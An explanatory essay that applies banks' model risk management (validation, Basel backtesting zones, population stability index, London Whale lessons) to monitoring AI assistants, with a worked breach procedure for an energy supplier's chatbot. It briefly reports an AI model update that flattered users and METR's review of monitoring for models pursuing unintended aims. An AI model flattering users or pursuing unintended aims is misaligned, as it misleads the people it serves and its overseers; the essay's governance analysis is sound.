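A bank that uses a model to predict which mortgage borrowers will default enters it in an inventory, which describes each of the bank's models in enough detail to understand its risks. The bank then ranks the models by how consequential they are. The American guidance now in force, the Federal Reserve's *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), calls this materiality and bases it on the model's purpose and its exposure, such as the size of the portfolio it affects. A model that sets prices for £5 billion of mortgages would rank above one that forecasts how much cash a branch needs, even if the cash model is mathematically more complicated.

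Validation normally comes before first use. Reviewers examine the model's design, assumptions and data, and compare its predictions with cases its developers did not use to build it. After approval, the bank monitors whether the model still performs as expected and compares the model's predictions with actual outcomes. Suppose the model predicted that 200 of 10,000 borrowers would default within a year, and 300 did. If defaults were independent, the standard deviation of the number of defaults would be about 14, and chance could not explain a gap of 100. But a recession affects many borrowers at once, so the bank still has to find out whether the model was wrong or the year was unusually bad.

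Criticism of a model achieves little if nobody has to respond to it. In 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises America's national banks, issued *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management*. It calls for "effective challenge" by people with the incentive to find faults, the competence to recognise them and the influence to get them fixed. The expert testers who thought OpenAI's model felt slightly off after the update that made it flatter users were competent to recognise the fault, but the company released the update anyway.

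The 2011 guidance also explains that a model's users are unreliable critics because they tend to accept results that favour them and concentrate on the parts of the model that affect their own performance figures or pay. In the supplier's case, the head of customer service would probably question a sudden fall in the assistant's score more closely than a sudden rise, so someone outside that department should also see the results.

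### American guidance from 2011 to 2026

The 2011 document, known as SR 11-7 after the number of the Federal Reserve's covering letter, extended earlier guidance on validation to the whole life of a model. The letter, *Guidance on Model Risk Management*, applied the guidance to every banking organisation the Federal Reserve supervised, allowing for differences in size and complexity. A third regulator, the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC), adopted it in 2017.

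On 17 April 2026, the three agencies replaced it with SR 26-2. The new guidance keeps the main parts of the cycle but is less demanding. It is mainly for banks with more than $30 billion in assets and covers only "complex" quantitative methods. Where the old text said that banks "should" do something, the new one usually describes what "sound practice" involves. It also says the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, not on how the bank arranges its departments.

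SR 26-2 is not enforceable. A bank that departs from it will not face supervisory criticism for that alone, but regulators can still act if poor control of models leads to unsafe practices or violations of law.

A footnote in the guidance excludes generative AI (including language models) and agentic AI (which takes actions) because both are "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance therefore covers a bank's machine-learning model for credit scores but not its customer chatbot. The agencies expect banks to determine the controls on excluded systems through their own risk management. The OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026), the bulletin that accompanied the change, said the agencies would soon ask for information about how banks use AI, including generative and agentic AI.

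### The OCC's framework for "super intelligence"

On 4 November 2026, the OCC partly filled this gap with guidance for its own bank examiners, which it announced in *Super Intelligence* (2026). Despite its title, the guidance covers ordinary chatbots, because the OCC, following an executive order, now uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence.

The framework suggests ranking a system by the harm it could do, its autonomy and how closely people oversee it, rather than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rule-based agent that can start payments may be riskier than an advanced model that only helps staff draft documents. By the same reasoning, the energy supplier's assistant would move to a higher risk rank if it were allowed to change a customer's tariff, even if the model and its Monday score stayed the same.

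The law firm Morrison Foerster's summary *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026) reports that banks may set monitoring metrics, thresholds, reporting and escalation according to a system's potential consequences, autonomy, expected variability and rate of change. Expected variability corresponds to run noise. If an assistant's score has a standard deviation of 1 point between runs, a limit 3 points below the baseline is three standard deviations away. For an agent with a standard deviation of 3 points, the same limit is only one standard deviation away and would cause a false alarm in about 16% of checks.

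The framework also says that monitoring may cover rare events that could cause material harm, as well as average performance. A fixed test set is poorly suited to finding these events. Suppose an assistant handles 100,000 conversations a month and gives a dangerous answer in one of every 20,000. Five customers a month would receive such an answer, but a run of 200 randomly chosen questions would trigger one only about 1% of the time. The framework mentions observing the live system in real time, which can catch events that no test question covers.

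Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the framework sets no expectations or enforceable standards, and that the OCC doesn't expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC is also unlikely to recommend specific numbers, because under its general policy on guidance it intends to limit the use of numerical thresholds. A bank therefore has to choose its own tolerance bands, as the supplier does.

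### Britain, Canada and Singapore

Other countries have gone further in applying model risk management to AI. The table compares their main documents with the American guidance.

| Country | Document and status | Who it covers | Generative AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | SR 26-2, issued April 2026 | Mainly banks with over $30 billion in assets | Excluded |
| United Kingdom | SS1/23, in effect since May 2024 | Banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital | Not excluded |
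| Canada | Guideline E-23, issued September 2025, to take effect in May 2027 | Federally regulated banks, insurers and other financial institutions | Within a definition that names AI methods |
| Singapore | Guidelines on AI risk management, proposed November 2025 | All financial institutions | Named explicitly, along with AI agents |

Much of the difference comes from how a model is defined. SR 11-7 required a model's output to be quantitative, so a chatbot's written answers would have fitted poorly even without the later exclusion. The Bank of England's SS1/23 accepts qualitative output. It also makes a senior manager personally accountable for the bank's framework, so the bank has a named person to press when a check fails.

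Canada's financial supervisor includes AI and machine-learning methods in its definition of a model, which makes it harder for a bank there to argue that its chatbot falls outside model risk management. Singapore's central bank addresses AI separately. It published an information paper on AI model risk in December 2024 after reviewing banks' practices, and its proposed guidelines call for an inventory of AI uses, an assessment of how much each one matters, and controls that continue after launch.

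These documents mostly cover who is responsible and what a bank should consider. They do not specify how many test questions an assistant needs or how far its score may fall.

### The Basel traffic light

Banking does have one monitoring rule with exact limits and an automatic penalty, and it applies to value-at-risk, a forecast of trading losses. If a bank's 99% one-day value-at-risk is £10 million, its model predicts that the bank will lose more than £10 million on only one trading day in 100. A day with a loss above that forecast is called an exception. The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision, which sets international standards for bank regulators, has national supervisors count a bank's exceptions over 250 trading days, about a year.

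If the model's true coverage is *c*, meaning that losses stay within the forecast on a share *c* of days, and days are independent, the probability of exactly *k* exceptions is

$$\Pr(X = k) = \binom{250}{k}(1-c)^k\, c^{\,250-k}$$

The Basel Committee's *Supervisory framework for the use of "backtesting"* (1996) defined a green zone for up to four exceptions, a yellow zone (amber in the current standard) for five to nine, and a red zone for ten or more. The table gives the chance of each result, using the probabilities in the Basel Committee's *Guidance on use of the internal models approach*.

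| True coverage | Average exceptions | Green | Amber | Red |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 99% (accurate) | 2.5 | 89.2% | 10.8% | 0.03% |
| 98% | 5 | 43.9% | 53.1% | 3.0% |
| 97% | 7.5 | 12.8% | 65.1% | 22.1% |
| 95% | 12.5 | 0.5% | 19.0% | 80.5% |

An accurate model therefore leaves the green zone about 11% of the time, while a model with twice the intended rate of exceptions stays green about 44% of the time. No single limit would avoid both errors, so the Committee chose three zones. The flaws that go undetected can also be large. If results are normally distributed, a model that covers 97% of days instead of 99% understates the risk figure by nearly a fifth, because it forecasts 1.88 standard deviations instead of 2.33.

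Each zone has a price. The bank multiplies the requirement that its model produces by a factor that rises with the number of exceptions:

| Exceptions | 0–4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier | 1.50 | 1.70 | 1.76 | 1.83 | 1.88 | 1.92 | 2.00 |

If the model's figure is £100 million, the bank must hold £150 million of capital in the green zone, £170 million with five exceptions and £200 million in the red zone. The increase from £150 million to £170 million, about 13%, has a statistical basis. Five exceptions in 250 days suggest 98% coverage, and for a normal distribution, moving the forecast from the 98th to the 99th percentile raises it by about the same proportion. The Committee also considered that extreme losses may be more common in real markets than a normal distribution implies.

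In the yellow zone of the 1996 framework, the supervisor presumes that a higher multiplier is due unless the bank can show that its model is sound. The bank has to document every exception, and the framework suggests sorting them by cause, such as wrong data, an imprecise model, bad luck or trades made during the day. Ten exceptions lead to an almost automatic increase in the multiplier, although the Committee acknowledges that a sudden change in the markets can by itself cause several exceptions. The formula assumes that days are independent, so its probabilities are too optimistic when bad days come in clusters.

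Some details of the test would also be useful to the energy supplier. Banks compare each forecast with the actual profit or loss and with a hypothetical one that assumes they made no new trades that day. The hypothetical result tests the calculation, much as a fixed test set does, while the actual result includes everything that happened. The larger of the two exception counts determines the zone. The Basel Committee's current standard, *Internal models approach*, also counts a day with missing data as an exception, so a bank gains nothing from a failed calculation. The operator of a public Claude tracker, by contrast, deleted 21 incomplete runs.

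The same standard sets tests for individual trading desks. A desk that has more than 12 exceptions at the 99% level in a year loses permission to use the model and has to use a standard formula instead. This limit catches only bad failures, since a model with 95% coverage would exceed it just 48% of the time. In another test, the risk model's profit or loss must closely follow the figure from the desk's pricing systems for the same positions, and a rank correlation below 0.70 disqualifies the desk. This test checks that the model the supervisor approved resembles the calculations the traders rely on. Anthropic lacked a similar safeguard when some of its staff were using a different build of Claude Code from its customers.

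The traffic light is slow because each day adds only one result, whereas the supplier gets 200 every Monday. If coverage drops to 95%, an exception occurs every 20 trading days on average, so a bank that already had two exceptions would take about 60 trading days, or three months, to reach the amber zone.

### The population stability index

Lenders also monitor who is applying for loans. They divide credit scores into bands, often ten, and compare the share of applicants in each band with the share when they built the model. The population stability index (PSI) sums up the difference:

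$$PSI = \sum_{i=1}^{B} (a_i - e_i)\,\ln\frac{a_i}{e_i}$$

Here *B* is the number of bands, *aᵢ* is the current share in band *i* and *eᵢ* is the original share. The index is zero if the shares have not changed. By custom, lenders treat a value below 0.10 as stable, one from 0.10 to 0.25 as a reason to look more closely, and one above 0.25 as a major shift.

The supplier could use the index to detect a change in what customers ask, which the Monday check cannot do. At launch, 80% of questions concerned bills and 20% concerned tariffs. When half of all customers began asking about tariffs, the index would have been

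$$(0.5 - 0.8)\ln\frac{0.5}{0.8} + (0.5 - 0.2)\ln\frac{0.5}{0.2} = 0.14 + 0.27 \approx 0.42$$

This is well above 0.25, and the share of acceptable answers in real conversations had indeed fallen by 4.5 points.

The cut-offs are conventions because no calculation links them to a false alarm rate or to a loss. If the population has not changed, the index roughly follows a chi-squared distribution with *B* − 1 degrees of freedom, scaled by (1/*n* + 1/*m*), where *B* is the number of bands and *n* and *m* are the two sample sizes. With ten equal bands and 200 people in each sample, the index would then exceed 0.10 about 35% of the time. With 2,000 people in each, it would almost never exceed 0.10, and a value as low as 0.017 would be significant at the 5% level.

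The index also doesn't measure the consequences of a change in the mix of enquiries. If tariff questions rose from 20% to 30% of enquiries, the index would be only 0.05, although the assistant's pass rate with real customers would fall by 1.5 percentage points. If reports of gas leaks tripled from 0.2% to 0.6%, the index would be 0.004. A deployer should therefore set its own limits for the index and count emergency topics separately.

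The formula also divides by zero when a new topic appears, such as a government rebate that did not exist at launch but now accounts for 2% of questions. Analysts usually replace the zero with a small number, but the choice of number affects the result. Setting the original share to 0.1% adds 0.06 to the index, while setting it to 0.001% adds 0.15, which is enough by itself to pass the first cut-off.

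### The London Whale

Good risk limits are of little use if managers can ignore them. In 2012, traders in JPMorgan Chase's London office lost at least $6.2 billion on credit derivatives, contracts whose value depends on whether borrowers repay their debts. The trades became known as the "London Whale" because of their size. According to the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations' *JPMorgan Chase Whale Trades* (2013), staff "routinely disregarded" breaches of risk limits and manipulated models to make the risk look smaller. The unit breached its limits more than 330 times in the first four months of 2012.

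The events around value-at-risk are the most relevant to AI monitoring. When the unit exceeded its limit, the bank temporarily raised the limit, then approved a new model that roughly halved the reported risk. The bank did not lower the limit to match, and traders used the extra room to take more risk. The bank's own inquiry later found that a spreadsheet in the new model had divided by the sum of two numbers instead of their average, which made its measure of volatility too low.

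A deployer could make the same mistake with a judge model. Suppose the supplier's approved assistant scored 90% with the old judge, and the red limit is 87%. After a breach, staff switch to a new judge that would have given the approved assistant 95%. If they leave the limit at 87%, the score can fall by 8 points instead of 3 before anyone has to act. Each step might look reasonable to the person taking it, since the new judge may well be more accurate. The supplier can prevent the mistake by running both judges on the same answers, setting a new limit from the new baseline, and keeping the same judge while a breach is open.

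The subcommittee recommended that regulators investigate breached limits and new models that substantially reduce a bank's reported risk. Risk standards for large American banks in the Code of Federal Regulations (2023) include a section on handling breached limits. The case also shows that a limit, a model review and a supervisor are not enough, since JPMorgan had all three. The subcommittee found that the bank had dodged the OCC's oversight too easily.

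### How an AI assistant differs from a bank's models

A bank learns the next day whether a trading loss exceeded its forecast, and within a few years whether a borrower has defaulted. The energy supplier, however, may never learn that its assistant told a customer the wrong exit fee. It has to rely on graders for most answers, but it should use real outcomes where they exist. For instance, it could compare the exit fees the assistant quotes with the fees customers later pay.

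A value-at-risk model is also easier to score because it produces one number a day, and the bank counts an exception whenever the loss is larger. The assistant produces text, and a single answer can contain the right fee but omit the cheaper tariff and sound impatient. To turn that answer into a number, the bank needs a scoring rule and often a judge model.

A bank usually decides when to recalibrate its own model, and it can keep the old version to compare with the new one. The supplier has nearly the same control only if it uses a fixed version of the provider's model, and only until the provider retires that version.

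Secrecy is a problem in finance too, because banks buy models whose code and data they can't see. SR 26-2 says its principles still apply to these models, and advises banks to learn what they can about a vendor's design and development data and to monitor the results. With a language model, the supplier will learn little about the training data and has to depend mostly on results. The guidance also warns about aggregate risk, which can arise when several models rely on the same data or methods. If the supplier's assistant and its judge come from one provider, a single update could change both on the same day, and the judge might pass answers that contain the assistant's new faults.

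Many bank models serve one purpose, such as estimating a borrower's chance of default, but a single language model might answer customers, summarise complaints and draft letters about debt. An inventory that lists the model once would hide the differences in risk between these uses, so the supplier should list each use separately. The OCC's framework likewise suggests writing down what a system is for, what it is not for and which actions it may take. But customers can still type anything, so no test set will cover every use.

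Independence is easier to arrange in a large bank with a validation department. In a smaller company, the people who edit an assistant's instructions often write the test questions too. The supplier could fix this without a new department by having its compliance officer keep the reserve questions and set the limits, with the authority to pause changes to the assistant. The officer would also need enough technical help to understand the results, since the 2011 guidance calls for competence as well as independence.

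The greatest difference is in the consequences of a poor result. A bank in the red zone must hold a third more capital than one in the green zone, whatever its managers think of the result, but no rule raises the energy supplier's costs when its Monday score falls. Ofgem can penalise it for treating customers unfairly, but only after finding that it has broken a rule.

The capital rule also discourages banks from forecasting larger losses just to avoid exceptions, because larger forecasts raise their capital requirements every day. Deployers have no similar deterrent against choosing easier questions to avoid breaches. If a supervisor ever attached penalties to test scores for AI assistants, it would need to control the questions or have someone independent write them.

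Even in banking, only certain tests carry such automatic penalties. The broader guidance on model risk has none, and American supervisors have been applying less pressure. Law360's *OCC, FDIC Raise Bar For Examiners To Criticize Banks* reports that the OCC and FDIC have adopted standards to focus examiners on material financial risks instead of faults in process and documentation. Under these standards, a missed check or an unexplained breach might count as a fault in process until it causes a loss.

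### Does the discipline transfer?

The argument that model risk management carries over to AI rests on the parts of the cycle that don't depend on how a model works. A company needs to know which AI systems it uses, which could do the most harm and who can stop them, whether those systems predict defaults or talk to customers. The Basel Committee's traffic light test also shows that a weak test can be useful if the response is graded. The Committee knew the test would miss many poor models and flag some good ones, but considered a clear, imperfect rule better than judgement alone. The supplier's amber and red limits follow the same reasoning, with more data.

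Several failures at AI companies also resemble ones that bank regulators warn about in their guidance. A validator who compared OpenAI's release tests with its Model Spec could have noticed that none of the tests measured flattery. Under the 2011 guidance, users' complaints after Anthropic lowered Claude Code's reasoning effort would have counted as one source of challenge, alongside reviewers from outside the team.

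The argument against applying model risk management to AI assistants is that it assumes a stable model in a changing world. SR 26-2 describes ongoing monitoring as checking performance despite changes in products, exposures, activities, clients, data relevance or market conditions, all of which are external to the model. The American mortgage model that Xu studied fits this description well, because it had been frozen since 2015 while borrowers and interest rates changed. A scheduled check of an AI assistant instead keeps the questions fixed to detect changes in the model.

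Frequent updates make validation harder. OpenAI updated "chat-latest" about once every six weeks in the second half of 2026, so a validation that took two months would usually end after the model had been replaced. Using a fixed version only partly solves this, because the provider can still change its servers and harness. The American agencies cited rapid change as their reason for leaving generative AI out of SR 26-2. The OCC's later framework suggests adapting the scope, frequency and independence of controls for models that vendors update continuously.

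Banks' models change too. Many banks feed new market data into their value-at-risk models every day, and Basel's rules allow for sudden shifts in the markets. But a bank knows when it has changed its method, and it can keep the old method running beside the new one. The supplier often doesn't know when the AI model has changed and can't keep the old version running, so it can't assume an approval will hold until the next annual review.

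The objection is strong against a long validation followed by light monitoring, but much weaker against the rest of the cycle. Deciding what the assistant is for, ranking its risks, writing the questions and agreeing on the limits may take months, but most of that work remains valid when the model changes. The supplier then needs to measure a new baseline, which takes ten runs of 200 questions and can be finished within days. It should approve a particular combination of model version, instructions, tools and documents, and let that approval lapse when any of them changes. The supplier can then also use the Monday check to look for signs that the system in use is no longer the approved one, which banks rarely need their own monitoring to do.

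## What happens after a threshold is crossed

An amber breach is more often a false alarm than a real fault. With the energy supplier's amber limit at 90%, an unchanged assistant causes about 1.2 false alarms a year. If a real 2-point fall happens once every two years, the supplier gets 2.4 false alarms for every genuine one, so about 70% of its amber alarms are false. Switching the assistant off after every alarm would usually remove a working product, but ignoring the alarms would leave real faults running. A breach is therefore a governance signal, meaning that a named person must investigate or make a decision, even though the breach doesn't prove there is a fault.

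A badly calculated limit can make false alarms far more common. *Recursive Governance* (Narayanan and Nagaraj, 2026) simulated a bank with 17 AI agents. One common way of setting limits flagged about 90% of the unchanged agents in the highest risk tier, because it didn't match the sample sizes of the live test. The supplier would make a similar mistake if it based a limit on the variation in ten-run averages and then applied it to single runs. Those averages have a standard deviation of about 0.3 points, so a limit three standard deviations below the baseline would be 91%. An unchanged assistant would breach that limit about one week in six. Narayanan and Nagaraj also respond in two stages, so that one unusual result never triggers an irreversible action.

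### One amber breach from alarm to decision

Suppose the assistant passes 178 of the 200 questions, or 89%, one Monday. Staff run the set four more times over Monday and Tuesday, and it passes 179, 177, 178 and 178, an average of 89%. They leave the first score out of this average because they reran the set only when that score was low, so including it would pull the average down even if the assistant were fine. The fall of 3 points from the baseline is five standard errors, so the assistant has almost certainly changed. The average is between 88% and 90%, so the result stays amber.

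The judge model is the next possible cause to check. It regraded the calibration set that morning and changed only one of its 200 verdicts, so it can't have caused the fall. An engineer then compares the assistant's logged set-up with the approved one and finds that the model name, tools and settings match but the standing instructions differ.

The change log has two entries since the previous Monday. On Wednesday a staff member added an instruction to give shorter answers, and on Friday the provider announced an update to its servers. Both changes came between two checks, so the engineer can't tell from the dates which one caused the drop. She removes the instruction in a test copy of the assistant and runs the test set four times on the provider's current servers. The average returns to 92%, which suggests that the instruction caused the drop. If the average had stayed at 89%, the provider's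 update would have become the most likely cause.

Splitting the results by task type shows which customers are affected. The assistant still passes 152 of the 160 billing questions, as it did at approval, but its passes on the 40 tariff questions have dropped from 32 to 26. If half of all customers are asking about tariffs that month, the share of acceptable answers in real conversations has fallen from 87.5% to 80%, a drop of 7.5 points, compared with 3 points on the full test set.

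Two complaints handlers then read the assistant's answers to the six questions it has started to fail. The engineer first mixes in the old answers to the same questions and removes the dates, because readers tend to find fault with answers they know are under suspicion. All six questions concern fixed tariffs, and the new answers leave out the exit fee.

The owner of the check, the head of customer service, now has four options:

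- **Accept** the change, if the answers are still good and the grading guide was too strict about length.
- **Restrict** the assistant, for example by sending questions about fixed tariffs to staff.
- **Roll back** to the old instructions.
- **Report** the fault to the provider, a regulator or the customers affected.

The assistant handles 10,000 conversations a week, half of them about tariffs, and about 750 customers a week get an incomplete answer because of the fault. Removing one line takes minutes, so the owner rolls back the change. Staff also search the week's conversations for customers who left a fixed tariff after such an answer, and contact them. If the provider's update had caused the fault, the supplier would have had no change of its own to roll back, so it would have restricted the assistant and sent the provider the failed answers with their dates.

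A restriction on the assistant also has to cover any system that relies on it, such as one that writes follow-up letters from its answers. In Narayanan and Nagaraj's simulation, one agent's failure blocked the six agents that depended on it, while the other ten kept running.

The supplier should write down the deadlines before any breach occurs.

| Deadline | Who acts | Action | Record |
|---|---|---|---|
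| Monday, noon | Engineer on duty | Tells the owner and the compliance officer | Score, time, and versions of the model, instructions, tools and documents |
| Tuesday, 5 pm | Engineer on duty | Reruns the set and checks the judge, the harness and the change log | Every score, including incomplete runs |
| Wednesday, noon | Two complaints handlers | Read the failed answers | A verdict and reason for each |
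| Wednesday, 5 pm | Head of customer service | Accepts, restricts, rolls back or reports | The decision, the reasons and the explanations ruled out |
| Next Monday | Compliance officer | Confirms that the score has recovered and closes the case | New scores and the number of customers contacted |

If the owner hasn't decided by Wednesday evening, questions about fixed tariffs should go to staff automatically. Otherwise, an owner who delays the decision in effect accepts the fault. For a red breach, the supplier instead restricts the assistant before investigating.

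The record should separate facts from guesses. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) proposes a form for reporting AI incidents on which the reporter marks details such as dates and the number of people affected as known, estimated or unknown. In the supplier's case, the start date is known because the log shows when the new line went live, but the figure of 750 customers is an estimate. The form also allows for initial, follow-up and final reports, so nobody has to wait for a complete explanation before reporting an incident.

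### Who may reset the baseline or widen the band

The head of customer service may have had good reasons for wanting shorter answers, which are quicker to read and cheaper to generate. After the breach, the easiest way to end the alarm would be to declare 89% the new baseline, which would move the amber limit from 90% to 87%. Two more resets of the same size would bring the baseline down to 83%, with no breach left open. This could happen even if the owner is honest, because someone who asked for brief answers is likely to see a brief answer as an improvement and miss what it leaves out. In the London Whale case, JPMorgan also raised a limit after a breach.

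The owner knows the product best and should be free to propose a new baseline or a wider band, but someone whose targets don't depend on the product should have to agree. At the supplier, this could be the compliance officer. Narayanan and Nagaraj apply the same principle to the score for how much harm an AI agent could do. The business line assigns the score, and the chief risk officer or a delegate countersigns it. The owner could still narrow the band alone, since that only makes the check stricter.

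Widening a tolerance band is rarely urgent, so it can wait for a second signature. Until both people agree, the supplier can keep investigating each alarm at about £400 a time. The procedure should also forbid any loosening while a breach is open, and keep the original baseline on the chart after every reset so that a series of small concessions stays visible.

Some requests for a wider band are justified, and good records help to identify them. In their monitoring guidelines, Sidhu and colleagues recommend that organisations document how many false positives (alarms without a fault) and false negatives (faults without an alarm) they will tolerate, and count how many of each occur. The supplier expects 1.2 false alarms a year. At that rate, the probability of five or more in a year is under 1%, so if the supplier counts five, the assistant's scores probably vary more between runs than it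 had measured, which would be a sound reason to widen the band.

False negatives are harder to count because a fault that nobody notices never enters the record. The supplier can estimate them by planting faults in a test copy and seeing whether the check reports a breach. For instance, it could delete the page on exit fees from the help documents.

The guidelines also call for recalibrating thresholds at regular intervals, such as monthly or quarterly, and after major changes to the system. Frequent recalibration can hide a slow decline, just as repeated resets can. Sidhu and colleagues partly guard against this by asking organisations to log and validate each recalibration and to keep tamper-evident records. But someone could validate the statistics of each recalibration and still overlook the combined effect of several.

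AI companies have changed their own thresholds with little explanation. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, then at the non-profit SaferAI, 2025) describes a case at xAI. The company's draft safety framework, a policy on catastrophic risks, contained specific capability thresholds. In July 2025, xAI released Grok 4, which exceeded the draft thresholds on tests of hacking ability. The final framework, published in August, no longer contained those thresholds. This sequence doesn't prove that xAI removed them because its model had crossed them, but outsiders can't rule that out without a published reason for the change.

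### What is known about current practice

The broadest account of monitoring practice comes from the American standards institute NIST. For their March 2026 report, Rao and colleagues held three workshops in 2025 with government staff, companies and researchers, and reviewed 87 papers. They sorted what they found into six categories of monitoring, which could apply to the energy supplier as follows:

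| Category | What the supplier would monitor |
|---|---|
| Functionality | Whether the assistant still answers as it did at approval |
| Operational | Response times and failed requests |
| Human factors | Whether customers understand and rely too much on the answers |
| Security | Attempts to trick the assistant into revealing account details |
| Compliance | Whether the answers meet licence conditions |
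| Large-scale impacts | Whether customers in debt end up worse off |

The Monday check belongs almost entirely to the first category, although its fairness questions touch on compliance. A normal score on it is therefore no reason to dismiss a warning from any other category.

Participants said they needed baselines and "deviation thresholds" that would trigger a review or correction. They were also unsure what an organisation should do about an anomaly and who was responsible for correcting it. Their comments show that people who work on monitoring regard the steps after an alarm as unsettled. The comments can't establish how many companies lack a procedure, because they come from near-verbatim notes and the participants were not a random sample.

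Some participants named as a major problem Goodhart's law, the observation that a statistical measure tends to stop working once people use it for control. If the bonus of the head of customer service depended on the Monday score, staff could write answers to the 16 failed questions into the help documents. The score would approach 100%, with little benefit to customers who asked anything else. Reserve questions that the staff never see would expose this, and the supplier can weaken the motive by keeping the score out of pay and performance reviews. The supplier can't remove the motive entirely, because the owner still has to spend two or three days dealing with each breach.

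Staff who investigate one false alarm after another eventually stop taking alarms seriously. Suppose the supplier sets a separate amber limit for each of ten topics, and each limit produces 1.2 false alarms a year. If real faults still cause only one alarm every two years, staff will see 24 false alarms for each genuine one.

Sidhu and colleagues recommend ranking alarms by priority and merging duplicates. A single server fault might breach the limits for billing, tariffs and response times at once, and staff should receive one case instead of three. Any rule that suppresses alarms should be auditable and should never hide a severe alarm or a new type of alarm. The supplier could then hold back a second amber alarm about the same tariff fault, but not an alarm about a first failure on a gas leak.

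People often notice faults that automated monitors miss. Sidhu and colleagues cite a 2025 study in which people reported 38.3% of incidents in generative AI cloud services. The share may differ for wrong answers to customers, because cloud service failures include outages and other technical faults. Even so, the supplier should investigate a cluster of complaints in the same way as an amber breach, with the same deadlines.

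Published safety policies contain few measurable limits. Stelling and colleagues scored the frameworks of 12 AI companies on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best existing practice on every criterion would have scored 54%, so companies could close much of the gap with practices already in use.

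The scores were especially low for numerical thresholds. On quantitative risk indicators, which measure how dangerous a model has become, eight of the 12 companies scored 10% or less. OpenAI, one of the exceptions, had a threshold that would be crossed if AI models improved by a generation in a fifth of the time it took in 2024 and kept up that pace for several months. No company scored above 10% on numerical limits for its safeguards against misuse, such as allowing at most 1% of attempts to get past a model's safety rules.

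The policies were also vague about what would happen after a threshold was crossed. Four companies scored 50% on commitment to halt development when safeguards prove insufficient, and the other eight scored 25% or less. Phrases such as "may consider" leave a company free to decide after it has seen the result.

These ratings measure written commitments, so a company with careful internal procedures but a short public document would score badly. They also depend on the raters' judgement, and SaferAI had helped the company G42 write its framework, which was one of those rated. In February 2026, Anthropic replaced the policy that Stelling and colleagues had assessed. The frameworks deal with catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and their thresholds mostly concern models becoming more capable. A deployer worried about worse answers on exit fees will find little to copy except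 the practice of deciding in advance what action a result will trigger.

### Duties to monitor, to publish and to stop

A law can require a company to monitor its system without requiring it to publish its thresholds or to act when a result crosses one. The European Union's AI Act requires monitoring of high-risk AI systems, which include some used in recruitment and some built into medical devices. Under Article 72, *Post-market monitoring by providers* (European Union, 2024), providers must collect and analyse data on a system's performance throughout its lifetime to check whether it still complies with the Act.

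Article 72 of the EU AI Act took effect before most of the rules it depends on. In July 2026, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed three sections of the Act on high-risk systems, until 2 December 2027 for listed uses such as recruitment and until 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. Article 72 is outside those sections, so it falls under the Act's general start date of 2 August 2026. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline updated in October 2026, gives the same general start date. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for "high-risk AI systems"* lists the duty as in force since that date for AI in certain regulated products.

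The postponed sections contain the rules for classifying a system as high-risk and the requirements that providers must monitor their systems against. Until these sections apply, it is unclear how much an authority could enforce under Article 72. The Act will also exempt most high-risk systems already on the market when the sections take effect, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. The provider of an older system will therefore need a reliable change log to know whether the Act covers it.

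The postponed sections also contain the main duties to act on a bad result. Providers will have to correct, withdraw or disable a system that doesn't comply, and deployers will have to suspend a system if they have reason to think it endangers people's health, safety or fundamental rights. Providers will also have to state a system's accuracy in its instructions for use. Deployers can compare their own results with that figure, but they won't be given a tolerance band. Technical standards might eventually help to set one. According to the European Parliament, only one of the standards for high-risk systems had appeared by October 2026, and it covers quality management.

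Whether an incident must be reported to the authorities depends on the harm it causes, not on the model's test score. Sidhu and colleagues list the EU AI Act's deadlines for reporting serious incidents as two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, 10 days for a death and 15 days for other cases. A chatbot answer that leaves out an exit fee wouldn't count as a serious incident. The energy supplier operates in Great Britain, and its chatbot for tariff questions probably wouldn't count as high-risk even in the EU, so the supplier's duties come mainly from its licence and consumer law.

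California comes closer to requiring developers to publish thresholds. Its law SB 53 requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a safety framework, and Stelling and colleagues note that a company can be fined up to $1 million each time it violates its own framework. The company still chooses what to promise, and the fines also give it a reason to be vague, because a precise promise to stop at a stated result is easier to break.

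The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) links a test result more directly to a consequence. Under guidance finalised in December 2024, the maker of an AI medical device can ask the agency to authorise changes in advance through a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the intended changes, the tests and pass marks for each, and the risks. For example, the maker of software that looks for strokes in brain scans might plan to retrain it on images from new scanners. If the retrained version meets the agreed criteria, the maker can release it without a new application. If it fails, the maker should record the failure and not release that version.

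Under the FDA's approach, unlike the energy supplier's procedure, an outside body reviews the pass marks before anyone sees the results, and a failure has a consequence that the product's owner can't negotiate. But the plans are voluntary and cover only changes that the maker intends to make. Detecting a change that a model provider makes without notice would still require something like the Monday check.

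### When a company grades itself

The compliance officer who countersigns a new baseline works for the same company as the head of customer service. If the company would rather not find a fault, a second signature from inside it offers limited protection. Participants in NIST's workshops asked how anyone could trust internal compliance monitoring when compliance failures were so common. Stelling and colleagues found few safeguards against this problem in AI companies' published frameworks. Seven of the 12 companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, and all 12 scored zero on promising not to interfere with the findings of outside evaluators.

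Outside evaluators are a partial solution, but the frameworks barely commit companies to using them. Stelling and colleagues report that only OpenAI and G42 described any outside check on whether their safeguards against misuse were good enough, and both made that check discretionary. Participants in NIST's workshops said that outside evaluations are often one-off events, and asked how to make them continuous. Like the supplier's approval run, a single evaluation can be out of date the next day if the system changes.

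Some evidence suggests that access to unpublished material changes what outsiders conclude. In October 2026 METR published a review of Anthropic's claim that its models posed a low risk of catastrophic harm through misalignment, meaning that they pursue aims their developers didn't intend. METR thought the claim was probably right, mainly because the models' abilities were limited. But after seeing examples that Anthropic had left out of the public version of its report, METR judged the company's monitoring to be weaker than the public evidence suggested.

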